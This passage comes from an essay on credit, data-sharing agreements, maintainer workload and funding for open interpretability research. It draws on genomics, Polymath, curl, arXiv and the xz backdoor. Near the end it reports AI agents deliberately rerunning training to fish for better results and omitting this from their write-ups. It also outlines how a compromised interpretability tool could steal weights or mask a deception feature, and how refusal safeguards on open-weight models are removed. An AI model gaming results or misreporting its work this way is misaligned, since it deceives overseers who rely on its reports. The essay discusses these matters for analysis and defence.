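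Other scientists quickly used the data, and published new information on 30 disease genes before the project's own draft of the genome appeared in 2001. Celera Genomics, a company competing with the public project, also benefited from the rule but did not follow it. It combined the project's data with its own and restricted access to its sequence.

### Fort Lauderdale and the duties of users

The Bermuda Principles set out the duties of data producers but not those of data users. In January 2003, about 40 scientists, database managers and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to fill this gap. The resulting report, *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (Wellcome Trust, 2003), applies to "community resource projects", whose main purpose is to create data or materials for other scientists to use.

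The report acknowledges that early release can conflict with the incentive to publish the first analysis of one's own data. It also concedes that nobody could guarantee producers that chance without restricting the data, which would defeat the purpose of releasing them early. Instead it gives three groups duties towards one another:

- Funders decide which projects count as community resources and make free release a condition of the grant. They also pay for maintaining the data and for the producers' own first analyses.
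- Producers release good data immediately and without restrictions. They accept that somebody will occasionally break the etiquette.
- Users cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing a prominent first report on the resource. Otherwise they may use the data in any creative way.

The report also proposed a new kind of publication, the Project Description. Producers would write it at the start of a project, describing the data they planned to produce, the analyses they wanted to do themselves, and often a timetable. Users could then cite the data before a paper on it came out, and could see which analyses the producers hoped to publish.

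The report rules out restrictions on the use of the data but asks users to respect the producers' plans, so it is unclear whether a user who finishes first may publish first. According to Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* (2019), scientists argued for years about whether the agreement tacitly gave producers the right of first publication. HDBI's *When To Publish Data*, guidance from a research programme in human developmental biology, describes the rules as mostly sound but calls the wording on users "distinctly problematic". *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*, a 2019 policy paper in Science with fifty coauthors, argues for unrestricted use.

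### The Toronto statement

Participants at a May 2009 workshop in Toronto tried to make the arrangement more precise and extend it to other kinds of biological data. They recommended that funders require early release of large reference datasets that many people could use. A group testing its own hypothesis could wait until publication, because its data were less likely to be useful to others.

The Toronto statement also limited what data producers could reserve. Producers should announce their plans in a citable document, usually a "marker paper", and could ask for a protected period in which to publish first. The protection should cover only analyses of the whole dataset ("global analyses") and ideally end within a year. Anyone could publish a study outside the announced plans at any time, as long as they cited the data. If another group's plans overlapped with the producers', the two groups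 should talk and perhaps publish companion papers.

The participants reported that papers by outsiders had rarely affected the producers' later publications. They were speaking from their own experience, and some producers who had suffered might not have attended. They also warned that data released quickly can change, so users should record the version. The same applies to feature dictionaries, because a label for feature 4,512 is useless if the features are renumbered in a later version.

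By 2012 many genomics institutes had added publication moratoria to their policies (Joly and Knoppers, 2012). Users sometimes broke them. In 2009, for example, a group at Yale published a paper on the genetics of addiction before the embargo on another team's data had ended, and then retracted it. The embargo had a definite end date, which left little room to dispute the breach.

### Credit as a condition of access

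GISAID, a database of virus sequences that opened in 2008, made this kind of etiquette a contractual obligation. Some laboratories had been reluctant to share bird flu sequences because others might publish on them without involving those who had collected the samples. GISAID's users register under their real names and agree to acknowledge the laboratories that supplied the data. They must also try to collaborate with those laboratories, and may not pass the data to anyone who has not agreed to the same terms.

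These terms probably persuaded some laboratories to share data they would otherwise have withheld. Scientists began submitting coronavirus genomes to GISAID in January 2020, and within about three years it had more than 15 million. But the terms also made the data harder to combine with other collections, and in 2021 hundreds of scientists called for coronavirus sequences to go into fully open databases.

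GISAID's control over access caused a dispute in March 2023. Chinese scientists had uploaded sequences from a market in Wuhan. An international group found them and reported that they contained genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can carry the virus. GISAID suspended the group's access, saying the group had published before the scientists who produced the data. The group denied breaking the rules and said it had offered to collaborate. GISAID later restored its access. A contract is easier to enforce than informal norms, but in this case GISAID both controlled the data and decided who had broken the terms.

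Medical journals have instead tried to reward sharing data. *Why you should share your data during a pandemic* cites guidance from a committee of journal editors that sharing data in an emergency should not count against a later paper. The committee also urges editors to prioritise studies whose authors shared crucial information early.

A contract like GISAID's would probably do more harm than good for dictionaries of open-weight models. It would have slowed Zaffino, who needed no permission for his experiments. Such terms make more sense where the owner would otherwise share nothing.

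### Measuring the cost of restrictions

The economist Heidi Williams used the competition between Celera and the public project to estimate the harm done by restricting data. Her study, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), covers about 1,700 genes that Celera had sequenced by 2001 and the public project had not. Celera had the only sequences of these genes for up to two years, until the public project caught up. Academics could use them for research, but nobody could redistribute them, and companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any product.

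Williams compared these genes with others sequenced around the same time. She counted later papers linking each gene to a disease or trait, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test for it. This comparison could mislead if the public project had sequenced the most promising genes first. She therefore also followed individual genes over time, to see whether research increased once the sequence was public.

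She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The effect outlasted the restrictions, so a short delay can apparently do lasting damage. This may be because researchers build on genes they already know something about.

Gene patents seem to have done much less harm. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. A simple comparison of patented genes with other genes would have been misleading, because patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them. Sampat and Williams also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes approval partly a matter of luck. Both methods suggested that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or products.

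The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A patent application discloses the sequence to everybody, while Celera's contracts limited how people could obtain the data, combine them and pass them on. Limits on access may therefore do more damage than ownership, though neither study tests this directly. For interpretability, this suggests that requiring people to sign an agreement before they download a dictionary is more worrying than releasing it publicly under a licence that requires attribution. The comparison is loose, because anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power can train another dictionary. But a two-year delay would be worse than it was for genes, since the model may be out of date by then.

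### The Polymath pseudonym

In genomics, people could usually identify the group that had produced a dataset. Credit was harder to assign in the Polymath projects, because participants built on one another's comments, sometimes within minutes. The polymath blog says that nobody could assess each person's contribution objectively, so the papers appeared under the name "D.H.J. Polymath". Participants decided for themselves whether to be listed on a linked web page.

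Pace Nielsen, not the Nielsen who analysed the first Polymath project, did not yet have tenure when he joined the work on prime gaps. In the retrospective by Polymath, he recalls knowing that his time might not count towards his tenure file. Even if he was officially listed as a participant, the committee might not regard him as a co-author. He was happy for D.H.J. Polymath to have the credit, but he considered himself a co-author and wanted to "take ownership" of his part. Colleagues told him he was brave, since everyone could see his mistakes.

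James Maynard had no permanent job at the time. He thought hiring committees might give him little credit because they would find it hard to judge his contribution. He accepted this because the second phase built on his own earlier work and interested him, but he deliberately kept working on other projects too. He was also in an unusually good position because he had already announced his bound of 600 under his own name.

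Some colleagues told Gergely Harcos, who was more senior, that a paper under a pseudonym did not deserve much effort, but his participation drew far more attention than his other work. Informal recognition like this helps, but a committee in another field may not hear of it. All three of these mathematicians chose to join, so the retrospective cannot show how many others stayed away because they needed papers with their names on them.

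The pseudonym also caused trouble with journals and universities. The journal that published the retrospective asked for the authors' real names. Tao later said that many contributors, including him, could not formally list Polymath papers in university reviews because of their institutions' authorship rules.

### Thirty-four names

Tao raised the question of authorship with participants in the Equational Theories Project in October 2024. The discussion is archived as Srinivas (2024), in *Authorship, Security, and Red Teaming Project vulnerabil...*. Tao leaned towards publishing under the project's name, with participants listed elsewhere. Mario Carneiro, who wrote one of the project's proof checkers, objected. He had heard a talk arguing that the Polymath pseudonym had in practice drawn attention to the famous people leading the projects, and he saw little difference between using such a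 name and not crediting people at all.

Tao then suggested listing everyone by their real name and describing what each person had done. Others proposed credits like those at the end of a film. Shreyas Srinivas, one of the organisers, worried that an unusual system would be risky for young researchers and that readers would still notice only the famous names. Within a day they compromised on an ordinary alphabetical list of authors, with film-style credits in an appendix.

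The finished paper by Bolan and colleagues has 34 named authors, including Nielsen. Seven of them give no institutional affiliation. The acknowledgements thank the project's many other participants, a few by name.

A companion document describes what each author did, using a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT. The roles include developing software, curating data, checking results, managing the project and writing the first draft. This helps a hiring committee because an alphabetical list of authors doesn't show who did what. A mathematician who found a difficult construction and a programmer who built the project's website can both get credit without either seeming to have done the other's work. But the document doesn't measure how much each person did, and a committee still has to know how much to value each role.

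Large physics experiments have often set a threshold for authorship in advance. *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026), an essay on authorship and AI, gives two examples from the historian Peter Galison. In 1988 the team running the SLD detector at Stanford decided that its physics papers would list every physicist in the collaboration as an author, and that the first would also name the engineers. In 1994 the DØ collaboration at Fermilab required authors to spend twelve hours a week on its work. Both rules are arbitrary, but people could know before they started whether their work would qualify.

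People below the authorship threshold can still get public credit. *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes a rule from the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science society. The rule suggests acknowledging these people with explicit roles, preferably from the CRediT list.

Authorship also implies responsibility, which becomes harder to share as a project grows. Srinivas pointed out that some contributions to the Equational Theories Project added more than 100,000 lines of code, so no author could check everything. This was tolerable for the proofs because Lean checked them. An interpretability project's role statement would need to name the people who vouch for each experiment.

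The participants discussed what to do with the work of somebody they had banned. Tao thought they should remove it if that took little effort, and otherwise keep using it and explain why. The banned person would not be an author, but could appear in the appendix as a former contributor.

### Proving who was first

Posting an idea publicly also creates a dated record. In 2017 an academic wrote on the polymath blog about being hesitant to encourage a PhD student to join a project. Two people had recently published a paper with the same title as a Polymath project after benefiting from its online discussion, and nobody else had received credit. Tao called this unfortunate but thought the format handled such cases better than a workshop would, where someone might use an overheard idea and leave no record. Every Polymath comment has a timestamp, so contributors can prove they had an idea first.

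This protects contributors against false claims of priority, but it does not give the student a paper. Someone also has to look up the record and persuade others to care. A timestamp is useful only while the record survives, and in 2024 Tao acknowledged that the Polymath wiki had no permanent home. Dates in software repositories can also be unreliable, because contributors can set the date on their own changes. A collaboration should therefore put important results in a permanent archive that assigns the date itself.

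Timestamped posts have worked reasonably well for establishing credit in interpretability. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They had used sparse autoencoders to recover known features from artificial data, and had tentative results from a small language model. The following autumn, two better-known papers, one from Anthropic, applied the method to language models, and both cited the post. Researchers in this field already think they should cite posts, at least the ones they know about.

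Anthropic's interpretability team also publishes short updates with preliminary results, which it has asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Publishing this way gets ideas out quickly but makes credit less clear. If an update suggests an experiment in two sentences and a volunteer spends three months doing it, the volunteer should get authorship and cite the update. Credit is harder to assign when Anthropic's own researchers are already doing the experiment and the update does not mention it.

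### Dictionaries, labels and failed replications

A feature dictionary is the closest thing interpretability has to a genome sequence, because it takes a lot of computing to make and may be more useful to others than to its producers. Somebody who releases one before writing a paper needs a short description that others can cite, but should not automatically become an author of every study that uses the files. The genome centres did not. Zaffino, for example, could cite Google DeepMind's dictionary and Anthropic's autoencoder as materials, and credit Lin and Chanin with the original idea. Treating everyone as an author would have listed dozens of people, most of whom did not know about the experiment.

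Labels need a different rule because one person can write many of them. At a minute each, DØ's twelve hours a week would come to 720 labels. An organiser could use a threshold like this for authorship, but it would be better to count only labels that pass a spot check on new texts, because a simple count would reward people for working fast. The database could show the writer's name beside each label, even if somebody later corrects it, so that occasional contributors get credit too.

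Failed replications earn little credit, and there are few places to publish them. A volunteer who spends two weeks failing to find a circuit may end up with nothing to show a future employer. The project could let people register a protocol before they start, and then publish the outcome whatever it is. Organisers could credit this work under "Validation", an existing CRediT role that covers checking whether results can be reproduced. The page for the original finding should link to the replication, or most readers will never see it.

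A registered claim can also hold up other people if the volunteer who made it disappears. Organisers could borrow from the Bermuda rules by letting claims expire, perhaps after a month, and limiting each volunteer's new claims to three times the number of replications they have recently finished. Newcomers, who have not finished any, would need a small starting allowance.

### Work by an AI agent

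Goldfine's scripts let an AI agent replicate a paper, so the person who uses them does very little of the work.

Mathematicians are divided over a similar question. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which had more than 3,300 endorsements by the end of July 2026, says that credit and responsibility should stay with humans. Timothy Gowers disagrees. *Mathematics is not rational, really!* reports his argument that if an AI read the literature, solved problems it found there and translated its solutions into a proof assistant's language, there would be nothing left for a human to take credit or responsibility for. Gowers and the mathematician Thomas Hales both cite the AI-generated disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, as a result whose legitimate author is an AI. OpenAI has likewise said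 it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely.

The essay agrees with the declaration and suggests that only an entity that intends to be an author should count as one. It also treats the question as political, because logic alone cannot settle it and mathematicians will do so by deciding what they value. Most journals currently seem to accept only human authors.

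Gowers's argument relies on a machine checking the proof, so it is weaker for interpretability. No program can confirm that an agent chose a sensible control or interpreted a feature correctly, so a person still has to vouch for the work. The submission should name that person and list what they checked. It should also name the model, its version and the scripts, and state that an agent ran the experiments. Goldfine would then get credit for the software each time. Someone who only typed the request and forwarded the output would get no credit for the research, since they could not vouch for any of it.

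### An agreement for interpretability

A version of the Fort Lauderdale agreement for interpretability could have six terms:

1. Before making a large dictionary, its producers post a one-page description in a permanent archive. It names the model, the people involved and any analyses they want to publish first.
2. They release the files as soon as these pass a few stated checks, such as a comparison with a randomised model. Every release has a version number.
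3. They may ask others to leave the named analyses to them for up to three months. Everything else is open to everyone from the first day.
4. Users cite the description and the version. If their work overlaps with a reserved analysis, they contact the producers, who have a week to answer.
5. Users publish failed replications in the same place as successful ones.
6. Funders and host sites pay to keep the archive running, and fellowship programmes count datasets and replications when they choose people.

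The three-month limit is a guess. Toronto's one-year limit would be too long, because Zaffino published his follow-up about a month after Anthropic released its autoencoders. With AI agents, a competitor might complete an obvious analysis of a new dictionary within days. This gives producers more reason to want protection, but it also means that a three-month wait holds up more of everyone else's work. Producers could avoid much of the problem by running agents on the obvious analyses themselves and publishing the results with the files.

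The third term is meant to avoid the argument that followed Fort Lauderdale. It specifies exactly what producers have reserved and when the reservation ends. After three months, anyone may publish first.

Enforcement would be harder than in genomics. The funders behind the Bermuda Principles paid for most of the sequencing and could threaten to exclude people who didn't comply. Dictionaries come from competing companies, universities and individuals with their own graphics cards, so no funder has comparable power over the producers. Neuronpedia may have the most influence, because producers want their work on a site that researchers already use. It could require a description before it hosts a dictionary, and show the preferred citation on every feature page. A company that doesn't need the publicity could still ignore the agreement.

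## Maintainers, money and AI-written contributions

An agreement like this needs people to read the descriptions, cancel expired claims and answer volunteers whose dictionaries won't load. Open projects call these people maintainers, and most projects have very few.

### What maintainers do

The Equational Theories Project used Lean to check its proofs, but its maintainers still had a lot to do. Bolan and colleagues report that the maintainers welcomed newcomers on the chat forum, turned discussions into tasks, reviewed proofs and scripts, and stepped in when the automation broke. They also helped people who were stuck and made sure proofs would keep working after updates to Lean's libraries. During the busiest period, the main organiser kept a daily log because piecing the history together later from chat messages would have been very tedious.

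Bolan and colleagues compare a maintainer's job to that of a principal investigator or senior postdoc on a large experiment. It takes research ability and software skills, but most of the time goes on organising other people's work. Automation can take over some of this. In an earlier project to translate a proof into Lean, Terence Tao posted lists of tasks and recorded by hand who had claimed each one. Scripts did this in the Equational Theories Project, which gave the organisers more time to review contributions.

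Their main regret was working out the maintainers' roles only after the project had opened, and they recommend doing it beforehand. The project had few maintainers at the start, so reviews were sometimes inadequate and some poor design choices became hard to undo. For example, contributors developed a theory of "free magmas" before realising that Lean's main mathematical library already had one. By then, switching to the library's version was not worth the effort.

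### How few people do the work

Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) found that nearly 400 people had contributed code to the Apache web server, but 15 of them had made more than 83% of the changes. Avelino and colleagues (2016) estimated that in 65% of 133 popular projects, the departure of one or two key people would leave more than half the files without a main author.

In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that sold a service for paying maintainers, about 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid, and about 60% had quit or considered quitting. Tidelift had an interest in the result, and unhappy maintainers may have been more likely to answer, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Distill's editors, who were also volunteers, burnt out.

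The software project curl, which transfers data over the internet, has many billions of installations. In *The 2026 curl team*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), introduces the six people who assess its security reports and make its main decisions. Nobody pays them for this role, though some of them earn money from curl support. One has contributed for 22 years. Another, Stefan Eissing, first contributed five years ago and has since written more of the current code than anyone else, including Stenberg. An open project can therefore gain a new central contributor, but it can't rely on this happening.

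### Who decides

A project needs some way to settle disagreements between maintainers. In the Linux kernel, Linus Torvalds has the last word. A single leader can decide quickly and keep the design consistent, but the project then depends on one person's judgement and health. Python worked this way until 2018, when its creator, Guido van Rossum, stepped down after a tiring argument over a small change to the language. Python's core developers now elect a council of five, in which no more than two members may work for the same employer. The project can survive a resignation more easily, but it has to hold elections and decisions are slower.

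The Apache Software Foundation owns trademarks, runs servers and handles legal matters for hundreds of projects, while a committee of contributors runs each one. Sponsors give money to the foundation but get no vote on the code, which limits donors' influence over projects. A foundation would involve too much paperwork for three people with a new library, but they can pay an existing charity to handle their money. Python has a council for technical decisions and a foundation for money.

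An interpretability collaboration could reasonably start with one leader and a few named deputies, then elect a council once it has enough regular contributors. Python's limit on how many council members can work for the same employer would be worth copying from the start, because many of the people best qualified to maintain interpretability tools work for a few AI companies.

### How many submissions five people can review

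Suppose 200 volunteers each submit two circuit replications a week, for a total of 400, and five maintainers each review 20, for a total of 100. The backlog would grow by 300 a week. After ten weeks it would reach 3,000, and a new volunteer would wait about 30 weeks for an answer, by which time most would have left.

An automatic check that rejects 80% of submissions leaves 80 a week, which the maintainers can handle. In general, they keep up as long as

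$$N \times s \times p \le M \times r,$$

where $N$ is the number of contributors, $s$ the submissions each makes per week, $p$ the share that passes the automatic check, $M$ the number of maintainers and $r$ the number each can review.

The maintainers in this example have little spare capacity. If contributors resubmit all 320 rejected replications once and a fifth of them pass, another 64 reach the maintainers, for a total of 144. If AI agents let each volunteer submit ten replications a week instead of two, 2,000 arrive and 400 pass. The project would then need 20 maintainers, or a check that rejects 95% of submissions.

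Better submissions can also overwhelm a project. If agents raise the share that passes from 20% to 60%, humans must review 240 of the original 400 submissions instead of 80. The curl project had a similar problem.

### From false reports to too many true ones

In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Somebody usually replied within the hour, but assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Most reports did not describe real security problems.

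Language models have made it easy to write convincing nonsense. The slide deck *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) dissects one report in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes how Stenberg tried to filter out such reports. He added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people admitted it on only three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Around the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities to remove the incentive for such reports.

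By October the reports had changed, and Stenberg was calling the AI-assisted ones "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Accurate reports take longer to process, because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Reporters who run the same tools send duplicates. The tools are good at finding bugs but often wrong about whether a bug is a security problem, and the reports rarely include a fix.

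In one week that month, about ten new reports arrived each day (Stenberg, 2026, in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). At that rate, the team would get about 70 a week, or 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each took one person just four hours, the reports would take 280 hours a week, or nearly 47 hours for each of the six volunteers.

The curl project then received a single email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, about three months' worth at the 2025 rate. It came from Anthropic's free scanning service, which a curl maintainer had signed up for. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the service rated one vulnerability as medium severity and the other 44 as low, and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. It supplied a way to reproduce each finding and, in many cases, a suggested fix. Stenberg thought other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately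 if the team had not asked for the scan.

The curl team had already changed its rules. Since 26 October, people have had to report minor vulnerabilities on the public bug tracker, where anybody can help assess them, while serious ones stay private. Stenberg estimates in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that over 90% of submissions in recent years were not serious enough to stay private. Public reporting gives attackers earlier notice of small flaws, which the team accepted because its maintainers were close to the limit of what they could handle.

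Proposed code changes had also multiplied, and Stenberg suspected that some people did not understand what their AI agents had written. The project now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

Other software projects have gone further. In 2025 QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, began refusing code believed to be AI-generated, mainly because of doubts about who owns its copyright. In January 2026 the company behind the drawing tool tldraw started automatically closing proposals from outsiders.

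AI-assisted work can help a great deal when the sender checks it. Over about a year, engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 flaws that the curl project confirmed and published, more than any other group or person had found. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the skilled people behind the tools, who also wrote several dozen changes to curl themselves. Aisle and the people who sent made-up crashes both used AI, so a rule based on AI use would treat them alike.

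### Research papers by agents

A curl maintainer can check a bug report by running the supplied code to see whether the program crashes. Interpretability papers are harder to check, and recent experiments suggest that AI agents can write bad ones with little human help.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics cards for each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

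The agents searched the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with engineering help on only one software bug. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. In the second, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both reviewers also complained that dense writing made it hard to see what mattered, which makes such papers more work to review.

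Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by their agents to hide or misrepresent results. The agents tended to abandon their more ambitious claims and report weak negative findings. Owen and Bye (2026) found a more serious problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Their group, Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain at similar training times, and Fable's did not improve performance.

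Both models then overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a method look better, and their transcripts show that this was deliberate. Fable described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. If random variation follows a normal distribution, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score on average about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. A maintainer who saw only the best run could not tell that chance had inflated the score.

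These studies are small, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, although a run with a second model failed in similar ways. Agents will probably improve, but a project that opens today would receive work from agents like these, and its maintainers could learn almost nothing about the quality of the research from how polished the write-up is.

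### arXiv's limit

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. It received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which announced a limit for every submitter. Since 1 October, each may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once.

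arXiv had tried narrower rules first. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, reports that in late 2025 it restricted review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to find an established one to endorse them, where an academic email address had been enough before. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-generated work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time and delaying good papers by days or weeks.

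A per-person limit deals with that problem but does little about the total number of papers. About 20,200 people submitting two papers each would match September's figure. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting.

Avasthi (2026), in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, objects to the principle behind the limit. With AI tools and automated laboratories, a scientist may now get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi argues that this is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results, but the limit ties how much science is recorded to how much time moderators have. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. Avasthi says at the top of the post that Claude organised it from a list of complaints and ideas, and that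 Avasthi then argued with the draft and revised it. A blanket ban would forbid this sort of AI use.

### Closing the door or building better filters

The best argument for closing a project to strangers is that maintainers are harder to replace than contributions. If two of five maintainers leave because they spend their evenings reading bad replications, the project loses 40% of its capacity, and the other three have more reason to leave. Filters also tend to fail once people know how they work, as curl's form did. A small group could run its own AI agents instead and not have to decide which strangers to trust.

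curl can't close the door because attackers will use real flaws whoever finds them. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that ignoring them would betray curl's users. An interpretability project has more freedom. Nobody comes to harm if a feature label waits until March, so the project can refuse low-value work that would merely add to a pile. But it would be reckless to refuse a report that a widely used tool records the wrong activations. The project should therefore keep a separate, always open route for errors in its tools and published findings.

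For everything else, curl's limit on open proposals looks better than arXiv's monthly limit. Someone who does good work can submit again as soon as a maintainer accepts their last piece. The limit also caps the backlog. If 200 volunteers can each have two open submissions, at most 400 can be waiting, which is four weeks' work for the five maintainers even without an automatic check.

The automatic check could then be strict about anything a program can verify. A submission should include the code, the results of every run and a comparison with a randomised model. The server could repeat the experiment with new random seeds, which would expose most of the fishing for favourable results that Owen and Bye found. Agents can easily meet all these requirements, so a submission that passes should only get a place in the queue.

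AI reviewers could help order that queue. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it would have recognised a good one. A different AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave too much weight to its opinion. The project, not the contributor, should choose the AI reviewer, and maintainers should read a random sample of the submissions that reviewer rejects.

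The project could also ask volunteers to review two submissions for each one they send in. Beginners can do some of the reviewing, such as checking that a diagram matches its data. Maintainers would then need to examine only disagreements and important claims closely. None of these limits works if people can open as many accounts as they like, so newcomers may need someone to vouch for them, as on arXiv.

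### The xz back door

A patient attacker can earn people's trust. xz is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, and for years one unpaid volunteer did nearly all the maintenance. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained about slow progress and urged the tired maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually became a co-maintainer who could publish new versions.

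In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden back door that would have let the attacker run commands on many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. Most Linux systems had not yet adopted the new versions. The attacker had hidden part of the code in test data that people couldn't easily read and put another part only in the packaged release, so reviewers who read the public source code would have missed it.

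A similar attack on an interpretability tool could be valuable because researchers run these tools directly on models, and a library that records activations needs the model's weights in memory. If a laboratory used a compromised version on an unreleased model, the attacker might be able to copy the weights. A subtler attack could change the measurements, for instance by making a feature linked to deception appear inactive. Researchers would probably mistake the change for an ordinary bug, if they noticed it at all. These tools are also attractive targets because they change quickly and their few maintainers would welcome competent help.

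Some of curl's precautions would also work for interpretability projects. curl signs its releases, requires two-factor login from everyone who can change the code, and makes its releases reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild a package from the source and compare it with the published one. That comparison would have exposed the part of the xz attack that was only in the package. curl also bans "binary blobs", files that people can't read, but an interpretability project can't adopt that rule, because a feature dictionary is millions of unreadable numbers. It can at least store them in a format that holds only numbers, since some older formats for model files can run code when opened.

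Laboratories can protect themselves by reviewing one version of a tool, using only that version, and running it on machines without internet access. For the project, the most useful rule may be to require approval of every release from two maintainers who know each other outside the project. Paying maintainers would also help, since a maintainer's exhaustion gave Jia Tan an opening.

### Who pays for interpretability's tools

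Neuronpedia's software is free, but developing it costs money. Writing in March 2025, Lin thanks three charitable funds that support AI safety work, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, and the Survival & Flourishing Fund, for important contributions. He also thanks OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose data and code he used to start the site. OpenAI had already disbanded that team. Lin's organisation, Decode, has a donation page for Neuronpedia and SAELens, and a separate organisation, Ashgro, hosts the fundraising. The page lists only one donor, SAELens developer David Chanin, so small public donations are evidently not keeping the site running.

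The other tools have similar histories. Joseph Bloom, who also helped set Neuronpedia's direction, started SAELens. Neel Nanda, who went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wrote TransformerLens and later passed its maintenance to others, chiefly Bryce Meyer. NDIF, which runs the shared servers for large models, has had more secure funding, including a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2024. It needs that much because it has to keep expensive hardware running, while a library can barely get by on someone's spare time.

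Lack of staff limits what these projects can take on. Before 2025, Neuronpedia's own engineers had to build any new feature that researchers wanted and check it with them, which Lin found did not scale. He postponed most major changes for about two months to prepare the code for public release, hoping that researchers would then write the parts for their own projects. He still expected his team to do most of the work on new collaborations in the near term.

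Besides money, the projects need methods and models from others. Neuronpedia aims to adopt the newest methods quickly, and many of those come from Anthropic. Several groups spent months rebuilding the company's circuit tracing method, and Lin and Chanin were experimenting with its natural language autoencoders within ten days of their release. Google DeepMind's influence comes more from the files it releases. Outside researchers widely use its Gemma models, including in the Dallas example and Zaffino's work, largely because the models come with free dictionaries. A model without dictionaries is much less convenient to study, even if it is more interesting.

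The companies do not control which questions outsiders study, however. The AxBench results challenged SAEs, a method that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both promoted, and Chanin trains dictionaries for models whose developers did not supply any. Outsiders choose freely among the models and methods they can afford, but companies determine much of what they can afford.

An independent public funder could therefore commission dictionaries for models that volunteers choose, including models from several companies. It could also pay two or three people to maintain the common libraries for five years at a time, so that the libraries would not lose support if one company changed its plans. This would be cheap compared with training a large model, and it would let researchers test whether a finding holds beyond the models that happened to come with free dictionaries.

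## How published internals help people remove safeguards

Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack could download a publicly funded dictionary as easily as someone studying how the model adds numbers. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving that help. The AI company Thinking Machines says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, its account of how it decides what to release, that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is by studying open weights, and that this research has also made it easier to remove refusals from open-weight models. The same kind of knowledge helps developers build monitors. Sharkey and colleagues discuss two applications of this research side by side: watching a model for signs of unsafe reasoning, and helping testers draw unsafe outputs out of it.

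The harm from publishing depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.

### What people with the weights can already do

A company that hosts a closed model can train it to refuse requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban users. Someone who downloads a model can switch off the filters, leaving only the refusal training, which further training can undo. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed review of the evidence, found that retraining on fewer than 100 examples could undo even safeguards designed to resist it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model might resist thousands of steps of retraining and still be vulnerable to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars.

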